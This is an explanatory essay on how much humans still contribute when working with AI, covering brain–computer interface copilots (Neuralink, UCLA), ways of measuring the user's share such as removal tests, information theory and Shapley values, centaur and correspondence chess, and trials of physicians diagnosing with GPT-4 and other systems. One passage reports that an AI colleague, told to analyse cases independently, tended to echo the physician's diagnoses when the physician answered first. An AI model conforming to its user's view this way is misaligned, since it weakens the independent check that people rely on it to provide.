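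In *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person's own mind or body works, from a tool such as a calculator, which does the job for him. Smith's implant gives him a new way to act. Grok looks more like the calculator, because using it doesn't make him quicker or wittier when he writes without it. He seems to consider the implant and Grok together well worth having. In a video he edited with the device, he said, "Neuralink has given me freedom, hope, and faster communication" (quoted in Digger Insights' *Neuralink Just Gave a Man His Voice Back*).

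In October 2026 Neuralink went further and let an implant user hand over a whole task. Its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man who had lost his speech, building eight new features while he tested them. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, he can now think of saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a request, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer by itself. He also phoned his wife in a voice generated from his brain signals. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) cautions that the features are prototypes tested with one participant, and that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

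Another of the eight features has received less attention but matters more for control. The man used to press a button to start and stop the decoding of his speech. The new software detects from his brain activity when he is trying to speak, which helps because his disease is taking away the muscles he needs to press a button. But pressing the button also showed that he meant to be heard, and without it a detection error could broadcast something he had not decided to say.

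### The UCLA copilot

In shared control, a user's signals and an AI's predictions jointly steer a device. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* reports that engineers have mainly used it for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles tried a more ambitious form, an AI "copilot" that guesses the user's goal and helps to reach it. Lee, Lee and colleagues described the first results in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2024), and Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025).

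The study's participants, three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down, wore caps of electrodes, which require no surgery but pick up much fainter and noisier signals than an implant does. To steer the cursor, the paralysed man tried to move his left leg for left, his right leg for right and both legs for up, and he kept still for down. The healthy participants moved their hands or feet.

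The researchers had to make sure that the decoder was reading intended movements. Eye movements also produce electrical signals at the scalp, and people look where they want a cursor to go, so a decoder could score well just by following the eyes. Lee and colleagues therefore trained it on a task in which where people looked did not indicate which movement they were attempting. The words "left leg" might appear at the upper right of the screen, for example, and an attempt to move the left leg would then send the cursor up and to the right. Afterwards, the researchers could not predict where people were looking from the features the decoder had learned.

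In the cursor task, eight targets 2.3 centimetres wide were arranged in a ring, and participants had to move the cursor to the requested one and hold it there for half a second. The copilot used the decoded movements and the cursor's path to estimate how likely each target was to be the goal, then pulled the cursor toward each target in proportion to that probability. The healthy participants hit 2.3 times as many targets per minute with the copilot as without it, and the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, which covers the journal version, gives his improvement as almost four times.

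Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. After first touching a target, participants typically took 4.74 seconds to settle on it without help and 0.05 seconds with the copilot. The time they took to first reach the target did not fall by a statistically significant amount. So the copilot straightened the path and helped participants stay on the target, but they still had to head for the right place.

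The second device was a robotic arm. A camera located four coloured blocks and four crosses on a table. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the copilot grasped it, then released it near a cross. Without the copilot, participants had to hover over a spot for four seconds to trigger a grasp. On each trial they had to carry a specified block to a specified cross, with 40 seconds of movement allowed for each half of the task. The healthy participants succeeded in 25 of 80 trials without the copilot and 63 of 80 with it. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it.

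He did better in a longer task that let him correct his mistakes. He had to move all four blocks in a set order, and over seven attempts he left 93 per cent of them in the right place. This Life Mag reports 93 per cent as his success rate at the task, but the figure counts blocks rather than completed sequences. He typically needed about six and a half minutes, and UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not complete the task without AI.

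One paralysed participant is very little evidence, and he was not chosen at random. The researchers tested two other people with spinal injuries for a day, then stopped because their attempted leg movements did not produce signals distinct enough to decode. Other movements might have worked for them, but the copilot could not help people whose choices the decoder could not detect.

### Removing, scrambling and swapping the user

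The UCLA group compared users with and without the copilot. To find out what the human contributes, one has to keep the AI and change the human instead. In this removal test, someone takes the biological part out of a merged system, or replaces its signals, and observes what changes in the system's behaviour.

How much the human part of a brain-implant system matters is partly a design decision, as Neuralink's work with powered wheelchairs shows. In July 2026 the company showed trial participants driving the chairs by moving a cursor over live video from a camera. *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (El Español, 2026) reports that if the user relaxes or loses concentration, the cursor returns to the centre and the chair brakes gently to a stop. The chair therefore doesn't move without the user, but the engineers chose this for safety. If they had programmed it to carry on towards the most likely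 destination, the same user's lapse would have made much less difference.

A machine may also stop without its user only because it is waiting for a start signal, so a second version of the test replaces the user's signals with random noise. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which the interface detects a single mental state, such as an imagined movement, and a robot then carries out a fixed routine. Noise would eventually trigger the same routine, so the user contributes only the timing. In the UCLA cursor task, noise would make the cursor wander until the copilot pulled it onto a target, usually the wrong one.

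Lee and colleagues trained the copilot in a simulation, using artificial signals in place of a human user's, and rewarded it for moving towards the correct target. The system can therefore work without a human, provided that something else chooses the target.

The third version swaps in another user. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company took a model developed for one participant, P9, and used it for another, P2, with 99 per cent of its settings frozen. It still did better than P2's existing decoder. If that result holds for other pairs, most of what such software learns about one brain is useful for the next. Swapping users might then leave the cursor as fast and accurate as before, but the new user's goals would determine where it went.

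### How much is left when the machine does the moving

The user's marginal contribution is how well the user and the AI perform together minus how well the AI performs alone, which a removal test shows. This contribution depends heavily on the measure of performance, P. Suppose P is the proportion of trials that end on the requested target. With the copilot, the UCLA participants had a median success rate of 100 per cent. A copilot fed with noise would find the right one of eight targets about one time in eight at best, so the user contributes at least seven eighths. If P is instead the proportion of trials in which the cursor lands smoothly on any target, the copilot might manage that alone, and a hesitant user would only lower P.

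A user can thus lose her skill and still choose the goal. Whether an observer notices the lost skill or the remaining choice depends on what he wants from the arm. A warehouse owner who counts parcels moved per hour would see the woman steering it as a slow component. But if she wants a cup of tea for herself, an arm that brings someone else's tea in half the time is no use to her.

Information theory gives a way to measure the choice separately from the movement. The uncertainty about a goal, in bits, is:

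*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

where p is the probability of each possible goal and the sum runs over all of them. With eight equally likely targets this comes to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The user supplies all 3, even if the AI makes nearly every movement, because nothing else in the system indicates which target to go for.

Suppose the AI has watched this user for months and can guess the target with 95 per cent confidence before she sends any signal. The other 5 per cent is spread evenly over the seven remaining targets. Then:

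*H = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ (0.05 / 7) ≈ 0.07 + 0.36 = 0.43 bits*

The user now raises the success rate from 95 to 100 per cent. Her marginal contribution has fallen by about six sevenths, although neither her brain nor the task has changed.

Most of the remaining 0.43 bits comes from the times when she wants something the AI did not predict. Her signal carries only 0.07 bits when the prediction is right, but about 7 bits the one time in twenty when it is wrong, more than twice as much as an ordinary choice among eight. The average also treats all targets as equally important. If seven of them are songs and the eighth calls a nurse, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time could still be wrong every time she wants the nurse.

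The longer task with the robotic arm shows how little information can be needed to specify a goal. There are 24 ways to pair four blocks with four crosses and 24 orders in which to move them, so choosing one of the 576 possible instructions takes about 9.2 bits. The paralysed man took about 390 seconds to convey that much information through the arm. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, he could have picked the instruction in under a second, and a better copilot could then have done the rest.

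But he did not choose those instructions. The researchers generated the sequence at random and told him what to do, as they had to in order to score him. He was relaying someone else's goal, and a removal test would give the same result if the goal had been his own. An employee who relays her manager's orders to a machine would also pass the test.

### Feeling responsible for movements one did not cause

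People are poor judges of whether they caused a movement, so users' own reports are not a reliable test of whether they are in control. P9 said of Neuralink's newer cursor model that "it just glided where I wanted it to go". This is good evidence that the cursor was pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that P9 was controlling it.

In 2010 Margaret Lynn and fellow psychologists told volunteers to move a line on a screen through a brain-computer interface. The interface was fake, and a computer program moved the line. Volunteers reported more intentions to move the line when it moved often than when it moved rarely. They seem to have inferred their intentions partly from what they saw.

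In 2015, Nathan Evans and colleagues used a working interface and altered the movement on the screen so that it no longer matched the decoder's output. People generally felt less in control when the two differed. But when the decoder had performed poorly and the alteration corrected it, larger corrections could make people feel more in control. A copilot makes this kind of correction, so if its corrections match what the user intended, she may feel more responsible for movements to which she contributed less.

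Sensations from the body might make an implant user harder to fool, and so might the finer signals. In 2022 Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a paralysed man with electrodes in his motor cortex, and varied how well the feedback matched the decoded movement. Activity in his motor cortex reflected his sense of having caused the movement, and it also affected how well the interface worked. A study of one participant cannot settle whether a good copilot would deceive people like him.

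*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control, even though a highly autonomous system outperformed their direct control. Lee and colleagues warn that shared control may reduce users' autonomy, which can frustrate them and harm their performance. But *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which several users directed several robots, and giving the robots more autonomy reduced the users' workload without making the results less accurate. A tired user may well give up control that she would want to keep when rested.

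The reverse mistake is also possible, because a movement can come from the user's brain without her having decided on it. Erler and Müller ask whether a person would be fully responsible for a harmful command triggered by an "automatic" thought over which she had little or no control. If a flash of anger made a wheelchair lurch forward, a removal test would correctly show that the lurch depended on the user's brain, but it would not show that she had any control over it.

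### When the AI can predict the user

Suppose Grok learns from years of Smith's messages to predict which draft he will choose, and is eventually right every time. If someone then disconnects him for an afternoon, the same replies still go out. By the removal test, he contributes nothing. Yet each reply is the one he would have chosen, and he might be content with them all.

A person's choices can still have effects after the person is gone. When a woman dies, her house goes to her niece because she chose that when she signed her will. Smith's choices would likewise have shaped the model while it was learning from them, and if he had been a different man, the model would be different too. Detecting that influence would require removing him years before the test, because a test that lasts an afternoon can only show what the system depends on him for that day.

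An AI that acts on a model of someone but has stopped learning from him has the same weakness as a dead person's will, which its author can no longer change. Smith's friends, opinions and sense of humour change, so after ten years without learning from him, the AI would still write messages in his old style.

Zero is also a misleading score when each of two causes would have been enough. If two neighbours both report a house fire, the fire engine would still have come without one of the calls. Each neighbour's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although the house would have burned down if neither had called. Similarly, if Smith wants to say yes to an invitation and Grok has predicted that he will, either his signal or Grok's prediction would be enough to produce the yes, so each has a marginal contribution of zero.

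The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way of dividing credit in 1953. One imagines the parts of a team joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds when it joins, and takes the average. For a user and an AI there are only two orders, and a team with no members achieves nothing, so the user's Shapley value is the average of what she achieves alone and her marginal contribution:

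*½ × P(user) + ½ × [P(user + AI) − P(AI)]*

In the case of the fire, each neighbour now gets half the credit, which seems fair, and the shares always add up to the whole. With the UCLA arm, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials alone and in 10 with the copilot. An arm that chose its block and its cross at random would get both right about once in 16 trials, or twice in 32. The man's share of the ten successes is therefore 4, the average of the 0 he achieved alone and the 8 he added to what the arm would achieve at random. The copilot's share is 6. The calculation treats choosing the block and closing the gripper as the same kind of contribution, so it doesn't show that he made every choice that was better than chance.

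The Shapley value also protects a human part less than it seems to. It credits Smith for a reply that Grok had predicted, because he could have typed it himself. But a merged mind would exist largely to do things its user could never do alone. For those things, P(user) is zero, and if the AI does equally well without her, the second half of the formula is also zero, so she gets no credit by either method.

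A person's decision can seem to produce an outcome even when the outcome would have been the same without it. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who decides to do something while a second man stands by to force him if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones never wavers, so the second man does nothing. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for the act even though he could not have avoided it. By the same reasoning, Smith answered his friend if Grok waited and he picked the reply it had predicted, but not if Grok sent that reply without waiting. A removal test would give zero in both cases.

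But Frankfurt's example concerns responsibility, and Jones plainly lacks control, since the second man would have overruled him. We can find out whether a user has control only when the AI predicts wrongly. Suppose a man has asked his implant for tea at four o'clock every day for ten years, and the kettle now goes on before he sends any signal, so the test no longer measures any contribution from him. One day he wants coffee. If he gets it, he was in control all along, but if he gets tea, he lost control at some point in those years and can't tell when.

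## Human-computer chess teams and the shrinking human contribution

The rules of chess set the goal, so nobody has to guess what a player wants. This makes chess a good test of whether a person still adds capability to a machine that plays better than they do. Humans and computers have played together since 1998 in teams called centaurs. Most accounts stop at a famous 2005 tournament, but game records from the next twenty years show the human contribution shrinking until it was too small to measure.

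### Two amateurs and three computers

In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov at what he called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but their match with computers ended 3–3. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are not many, but the gap between the two men seems to have mattered less once each had a computer.

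Freestyle chess went further and allowed any kind of help, including other people. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online freestyle tournament in June 2005 under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers and four chess engines. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, who had a strong human colleague and his own computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. They also finished ahead of Hydra, a giant chess machine. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, but he denied it.

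Kasparov concluded in his essay that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He used "process" to mean the amateurs' skill in directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions.

This became the standard argument for partnership with AI. *How To Become A Centaur* (Case, 2018) explains the result by the different strengths of humans and machines. Grandmasters plan well over the long term but cannot search millions of moves, while engines can search millions of moves but plan poorly over the long term.

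But the final lasted only four games, and a different result in one of them could have reversed the outcome. Two years later, an entry under the name ZackS finished 54th of 112 in another freestyle tournament, with two wins, four draws and two losses, according to the table in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). Either the other entrants had learned the process by then, or it had never helped as much as one victory suggested.

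### What a rating gap measures

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which predict how two players will score against each other. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, the expected score per game is:

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players have *D* = 0 and expect ½ each. With a gap of 800 points:

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99*

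A side rated 800 points above its opponent expects to score 99 points from 100 games, for example through 98 wins and 2 draws. The best engines today are rated roughly 800 points above the best people, although the comparison is loose because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

Someone who would score 1 per cent against an engine may still have something to offer it as a partner. The formula predicts the score when the two play each other, but a partner's marginal contribution depends on how the team does compared with the engine alone. A partner doesn't have to find every move, as he would playing alone, and can leave nearly all of them to the engine and step in once.

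Suppose that once in every twenty games he recognises a position the engine has misjudged, and turns a draw into a win. Against an identical engine playing alone, the team then scores 52.5 per cent, an advantage of about 17 rating points. If he also clicks on the wrong square once in twenty games and turns a draw into a loss, the gain disappears. His own rating hardly affects the result. The amateurs of 2005 faced grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above them. Without computers, they would have expected to score about a third of a point in 100 games against those opponents.

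In July 2014, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, assisted by the 2008 engine Rybka 3, played four games against the much newer Stockfish 5. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, his account of the match, gives ratings of about 3050 for Rybka and 3290 for Stockfish. Under the Elo formula, Rybka alone would be expected to score 0.8 points over the four games. Naroditsky and Rybka together scored 0.5, which is too close to 0.8 to tell whether he helped.

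In the first game, Naroditsky followed Rybka's suggestion without thinking and lost a pawn he could not spare. Overruling Rybka lost him the third game and may have saved him the fourth. In the third, he rejected a capture that Rybka had correctly recommended, and Stockfish soon broke through. In the fourth, he played an opening he knew well, over what he called Rybka's "vehement protests". The pawns locked together, and Stockfish shuffled its pieces for some fifty moves until the game was drawn.

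### How the advantage faded

Machines without people were doing well in freestyle chess soon after the amateurs' victory. A team running Hydra won the second tournament in 2006, as ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports. In June 2007, Mission Control, an engine running by itself on 32 processors, won the main stage of the sixth tournament. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, and Nickel counted five of these among the ten who qualified for the final. If human help had been worth a lot, centaurs should have taken well over half of the places in the final.

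Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 850 performances in freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same move as Stockfish, but just under half of the top places when Regan ranked performances by the average size of their errors. His freestyle group also includes the engines that played unattended, which makes the comparison less clear.

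The clearest record of centaurs against engines comes from an online tournament in 2014, seventeen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Each of the 30 entrants played all the others and could choose before every round whether to play as a centaur or let the engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 55.7 per cent, which is equivalent to an advantage of about 40 rating points.

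Part of this lead came from the pairings, which gave centaurs White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so if they had played each colour equally often they would have averaged about 54 per cent, or about 30 points. Chance could account for the rest, since two equally strong sides would split 37 decisive games at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. Better hardware could also apparently make up for a missing human. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on unusually powerful machines, and against centaurs it won four games, lost four and drew 22.

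Nickel, who directed the tournament, writes that the humans still decided how long to think, sent the engines deeper into critical lines, compared different programs' evaluations and chose between moves that the engines rated equal. But they also slowed the team down, made mistakes in operating the software and sometimes interrupted an engine before it could find a key move. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014), a player's account of the same event, praises about 95 per cent of the chess but says that the remaining 5 per cent, such as games that people failed to turn up for, had a real effect on the standings.

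By 2017 centaurs had lost their lead over engines, at least in aggregate. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias and Steamhammer) includes a table of results that a participant posted after about 20 rounds of a larger tournament on the same server. Its rows add up to a score of 49.3 per cent for entries playing as centaurs, in 425 games, and 50.3 per cent for entries playing as engines, in 1,063. About nine games in ten were draws. The table has flaws, because the server sometimes recorded the wrong mode and the participant corrected some results by his own judgement. Two centaurs near the bottom, who scored about a third of the available points, account for most of the centaurs' shortfall. Other centaurs were close to the top, so a good operator probably did no harm, but the engine entry in second place was doing just as well without one.

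*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern Branwen's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because humans would soon be "only a liability". The economist Tyler Cowen had once held up freestyle chess as a model for future work, but in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), he described how the last human job in it had disappeared. The human had mostly decided which engine to trust when they disagreed, until engines became so strong that this was no longer worthwhile. Later, engines that worked on different principles made the choice matter again, but now a program makes it.

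### Correspondence chess, where everyone has an engine

Correspondence chess is the best remaining test of whether a human can add anything to a chess engine, because players may think about a move for days or weeks. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players in its world championship finals typically have 50 days for every ten moves.

Players used to win and lose many of these games. In the final that began in 2009, the bottom two of 17 players lost six and eight of their 16 games, three of them by default, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. In the final that began in 2015, the last-placed player lost only three, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd final, which ended in 2022. He won two games, one after his opponent apparently entered the wrong move and the other against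 a man who seems to have forfeited nearly all of his games. Leaving those aside, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts one ordinary win in the other 120 games, so more than 99 per cent of them were draws.

The 34th final started in December 2024. Tani (2026) told the federation's congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that by late August 2026 the players had finished 54 per cent of the games, all of them draws. The remaining games could still produce a win, since players may agree to draws early in dull positions and play on in livelier ones. But in *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at around 98 per cent.

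In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) explains that he used to win by adding more research to his engines' analysis than his opponents did. In one game, both players had followed a line from a well-known opening book. The book and the engines of the time recommended a continuation that left White a pawn up in a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, though the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He thinks such discoveries have become very hard since engines began to use neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples.

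Edwards still sees some hope in long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns, and tried one in the world final. He planned to induce Black to push a pawn step by step down the board until White could break through on the other side. After dozens of moves, the pawn had advanced far enough that Edwards believed he could force it onwards. But he would have needed more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another way, but the game was still drawn. The Spectator reports that he had spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game.

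It is hard to tell what all those hours contributed, because better human play can barely change the scores. If 98 games in 100 are draws and the side with the better human wins the other two, it scores 51 per cent, which is a lead of only 7 points by Elo's formula. A player who spends a month steering his engine away from a subtle danger gets the same half point for a draw as one who copies the engine's first suggestion. The championship tables also lack a comparison group, since everyone in them is a person with an engine.

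Correspondence players are trying to make the scores more sensitive. In November 2025 Nickel started a test tournament with a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win earns five points. In a draw, the side with more material gets three points and the other gets one, or each gets two if material is level. This may separate the players, but the one who comes out ahead might just have a better computer. A more direct test would have centaurs and unattended engines play both sides of unbalanced starting positions on identical hardware. Engine championships already use these positions to avoid endless draws. Until someone runs this kind of test with enough games, the evidence supports the claim that the human contribution is now too small to detect in results, but not that it is zero.

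### Was there a ten-year window?

Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that people will stop being useful to AIs before anyone can merge with one. He bases this on chess, where he says human-computer teams could beat engines playing alone for about ten years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which would mean until 2007. An engine did top the main stage of a freestyle tournament that year, but teams were still ahead of engines in 2014 and roughly level with them in 2017. Seventeen to twenty years is a better estimate for games that take a few hours. In correspondence chess, Edwards was still beating strong opponents with his own discoveries in 2017. The end date also depends on what counts as a human contribution, because the advantage shrank gradually and the records are sparse.

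Doubling the length of the window barely weakens Alexander's conclusion if a full merger is many decades away. Applying the figure to other work is riskier. A commenter replying to avturchin's post objected that one cannot generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. A chess engine can play itself millions of times and learn who won within minutes. A diplomat or a surgeon may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and an AI learning the same work would have to wait too, so a human partner might remain useful for longer. But a small community of enthusiasts did much of the work on chess engines, and in a field with far more money and computing power, the window could last much less than ten years.

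Case hopes that humans will always outsmart computers at something. He bases this on the "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged across all possible problems. But that average includes endless patternless problems that nobody will ever need to solve. A machine could therefore be better than people at everything they actually do without contradicting the theorem, just as chess engines turned out to be better at long-term strategy as well as at calculation.

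A merged mind would also differ from a centaur in how its parts communicate. Several of the problems on Nickel's list, such as wrong clicks and time spent operating the program, come from operating a computer by hand, and a good implant might reduce them. This would help a merged player avoid scoring below the engine, but it would not improve his ideas, and he would need an idea the engine lacked to score above it.

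Chess provides little evidence about the other things a person might contribute to a merger. Every player's goal is checkmate, so the human in a centaur doesn't have to supply the goal, whereas UCLA's robotic arm depended on its user to indicate which block to move.

People still play and watch chess, even though machines play it better. Tani reports that 221 players started the preliminaries of the latest correspondence championship, almost 23 per cent more than the year before, although fewer people entered the tournaments that lead to titles. FIDE (2025), the international chess federation, polled 10,000 viewers during the final of the 2025 Women's World Cup on who would win, and they split 52 to 48. Players have also improved. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes a study of 125 years of professional tournaments, which found that players born later matched Stockfish's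 choice of move more often. The increase was faster among those born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with strong engines at home.

Over-the-board chess, though, kept its human players by banning engines. Tournament organisers search players for hidden devices, and a grandmaster with an engine implanted in his head would be cheating. Centaur tournaments, which allowed engines, have largely faded away. Their other name, "freestyle", now refers to a form of chess played without computers, in which the pieces' starting positions are shuffled. Magnus Carlsen, who became freestyle world champion in 2026 (FIDE, 2026), won the decisive game from a completely lost position.

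## Medical diagnosis and other expert decisions made with AI

Doctors have less complete information than chess players and get much slower feedback, so human judgement might stay valuable in medicine for longer. But in most experiments that allow a comparison, people who took advice from a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone.

### Comparing the team with its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, Nature Human Behaviour, 2024) pooled the results of experiments with an earlier generation of AI, mostly systems that classify or predict rather than chatbots. A search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers. Of these, 74 measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. Those 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

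A team can beat the person in it and still do worse than the AI would have done without her, so Vaccaro and her colleagues compared each team with whichever member had scored better alone. Where the AI is the better member, this comparison measures the human's marginal contribution. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided the difference in average scores by the typical spread of scores:

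*g = (team's average − better member's average) / standard deviation*

They also applied a small correction for studies with few participants. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64 on this scale, but fell short of their better member by 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Picking the better member after seeing the scores slightly overstates its lead, since part of that lead may be luck. But luck can't explain why the result depended so much on which member was stronger. Teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the person, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54.

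The kind of task mattered too. Teams fell short by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and came out 0.19 ahead when people wrote or made something, although the second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that creative work splits more naturally into parts, so that a person can supply the idea and the AI the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

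The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and by late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again beat people working alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than one in ten, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether the person helped the AI. In those, the team fell short of its better member by 0.35. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the newer studies show the same pattern as the older ones and barely overlap with them.

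### Two trials with the same six patients

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the physicians could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

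For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the evidence for and against each. Then they chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored every part, so careful reasoning earned points even if the final diagnosis was wrong.

Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on the same cases, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and it scored 92 per cent, though that figure comes from very few answers. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

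Nobody knows why the physicians got so little from a tool that did so well alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these explanations. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial with a different result, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

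*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the six cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to work as a colleague. It made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticised both. Of the 70 physicians, those who answered before consulting the AI improved from 75 per cent to 82, and those who saw its analysis first scored 85. The paper gives the AI's own score as 87 per cent in one place and 90 in another, and neither group's score differed from it by a statistically significant amount. The new design probably did much to close the gap, but these physicians were also more used to chatbots than those in the 2024 trial.

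The trial also exposed a weakness in second opinions from AI, which is less likely to correct a user's opinion if it tends to move towards it. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. Yet in a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of a physician's independent diagnoses only 3 per cent of the time.

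### Knowing when to overrule

A person who is weaker than the AI can still improve its decisions, but only by knowing when to overrule it. Imagine an AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor who overrules it 10 times. In 4 of those cases she corrects a mistake, and in the other 6 the AI was right and she introduces one. The team's score is:

*90 + 4 − 6 = 88*

She corrected 4 of the AI's 10 mistakes, a rate many hospitals would welcome, but she also introduced 6 errors, so the team scored 2 points lower than the AI would have alone. If she had been right 6 times and wrong 4, the team would have scored 92.

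Overruling well gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find and more correct answers to spoil. The doctor in the example corrects 40 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and overrules about 7 per cent of its right ones. If she kept those habits while working with an AI that was right 80 times in 100, she would correct 8 answers and spoil about 5, for a score of nearly 83. With an AI that was right 99 times, she would correct fewer than one and spoil between 6 and 7, and the score would fall to about 93. In general, she helps only if:

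*c / s > a / (1 − a)*

where *c* is the share of wrong answers she corrects, *s* is the share of right answers she spoils, and *a* is the AI's accuracy. Her ratio is 6. An accuracy of 80 per cent requires a ratio above 4, 90 per cent requires more than 9, and 99 per cent requires more than 99.

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024 show the same thing with ordinary volunteers. Both used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. Volunteers spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Volunteers identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either managed separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

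*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) records what doctors did when they could overrule an AI. Forty-six physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of an AI called CORA, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

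The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. In 92 decisions, the physician did not adopt CORA's answer and only one of the two was right. The physician was right in 31 of these and CORA in the other 61. In 6 more decisions, physicians apparently abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared. Compared with CORA alone, physicians therefore gained 31 correct decisions and lost 67, which gives the 608, or 82.6 per cent, that they scored.

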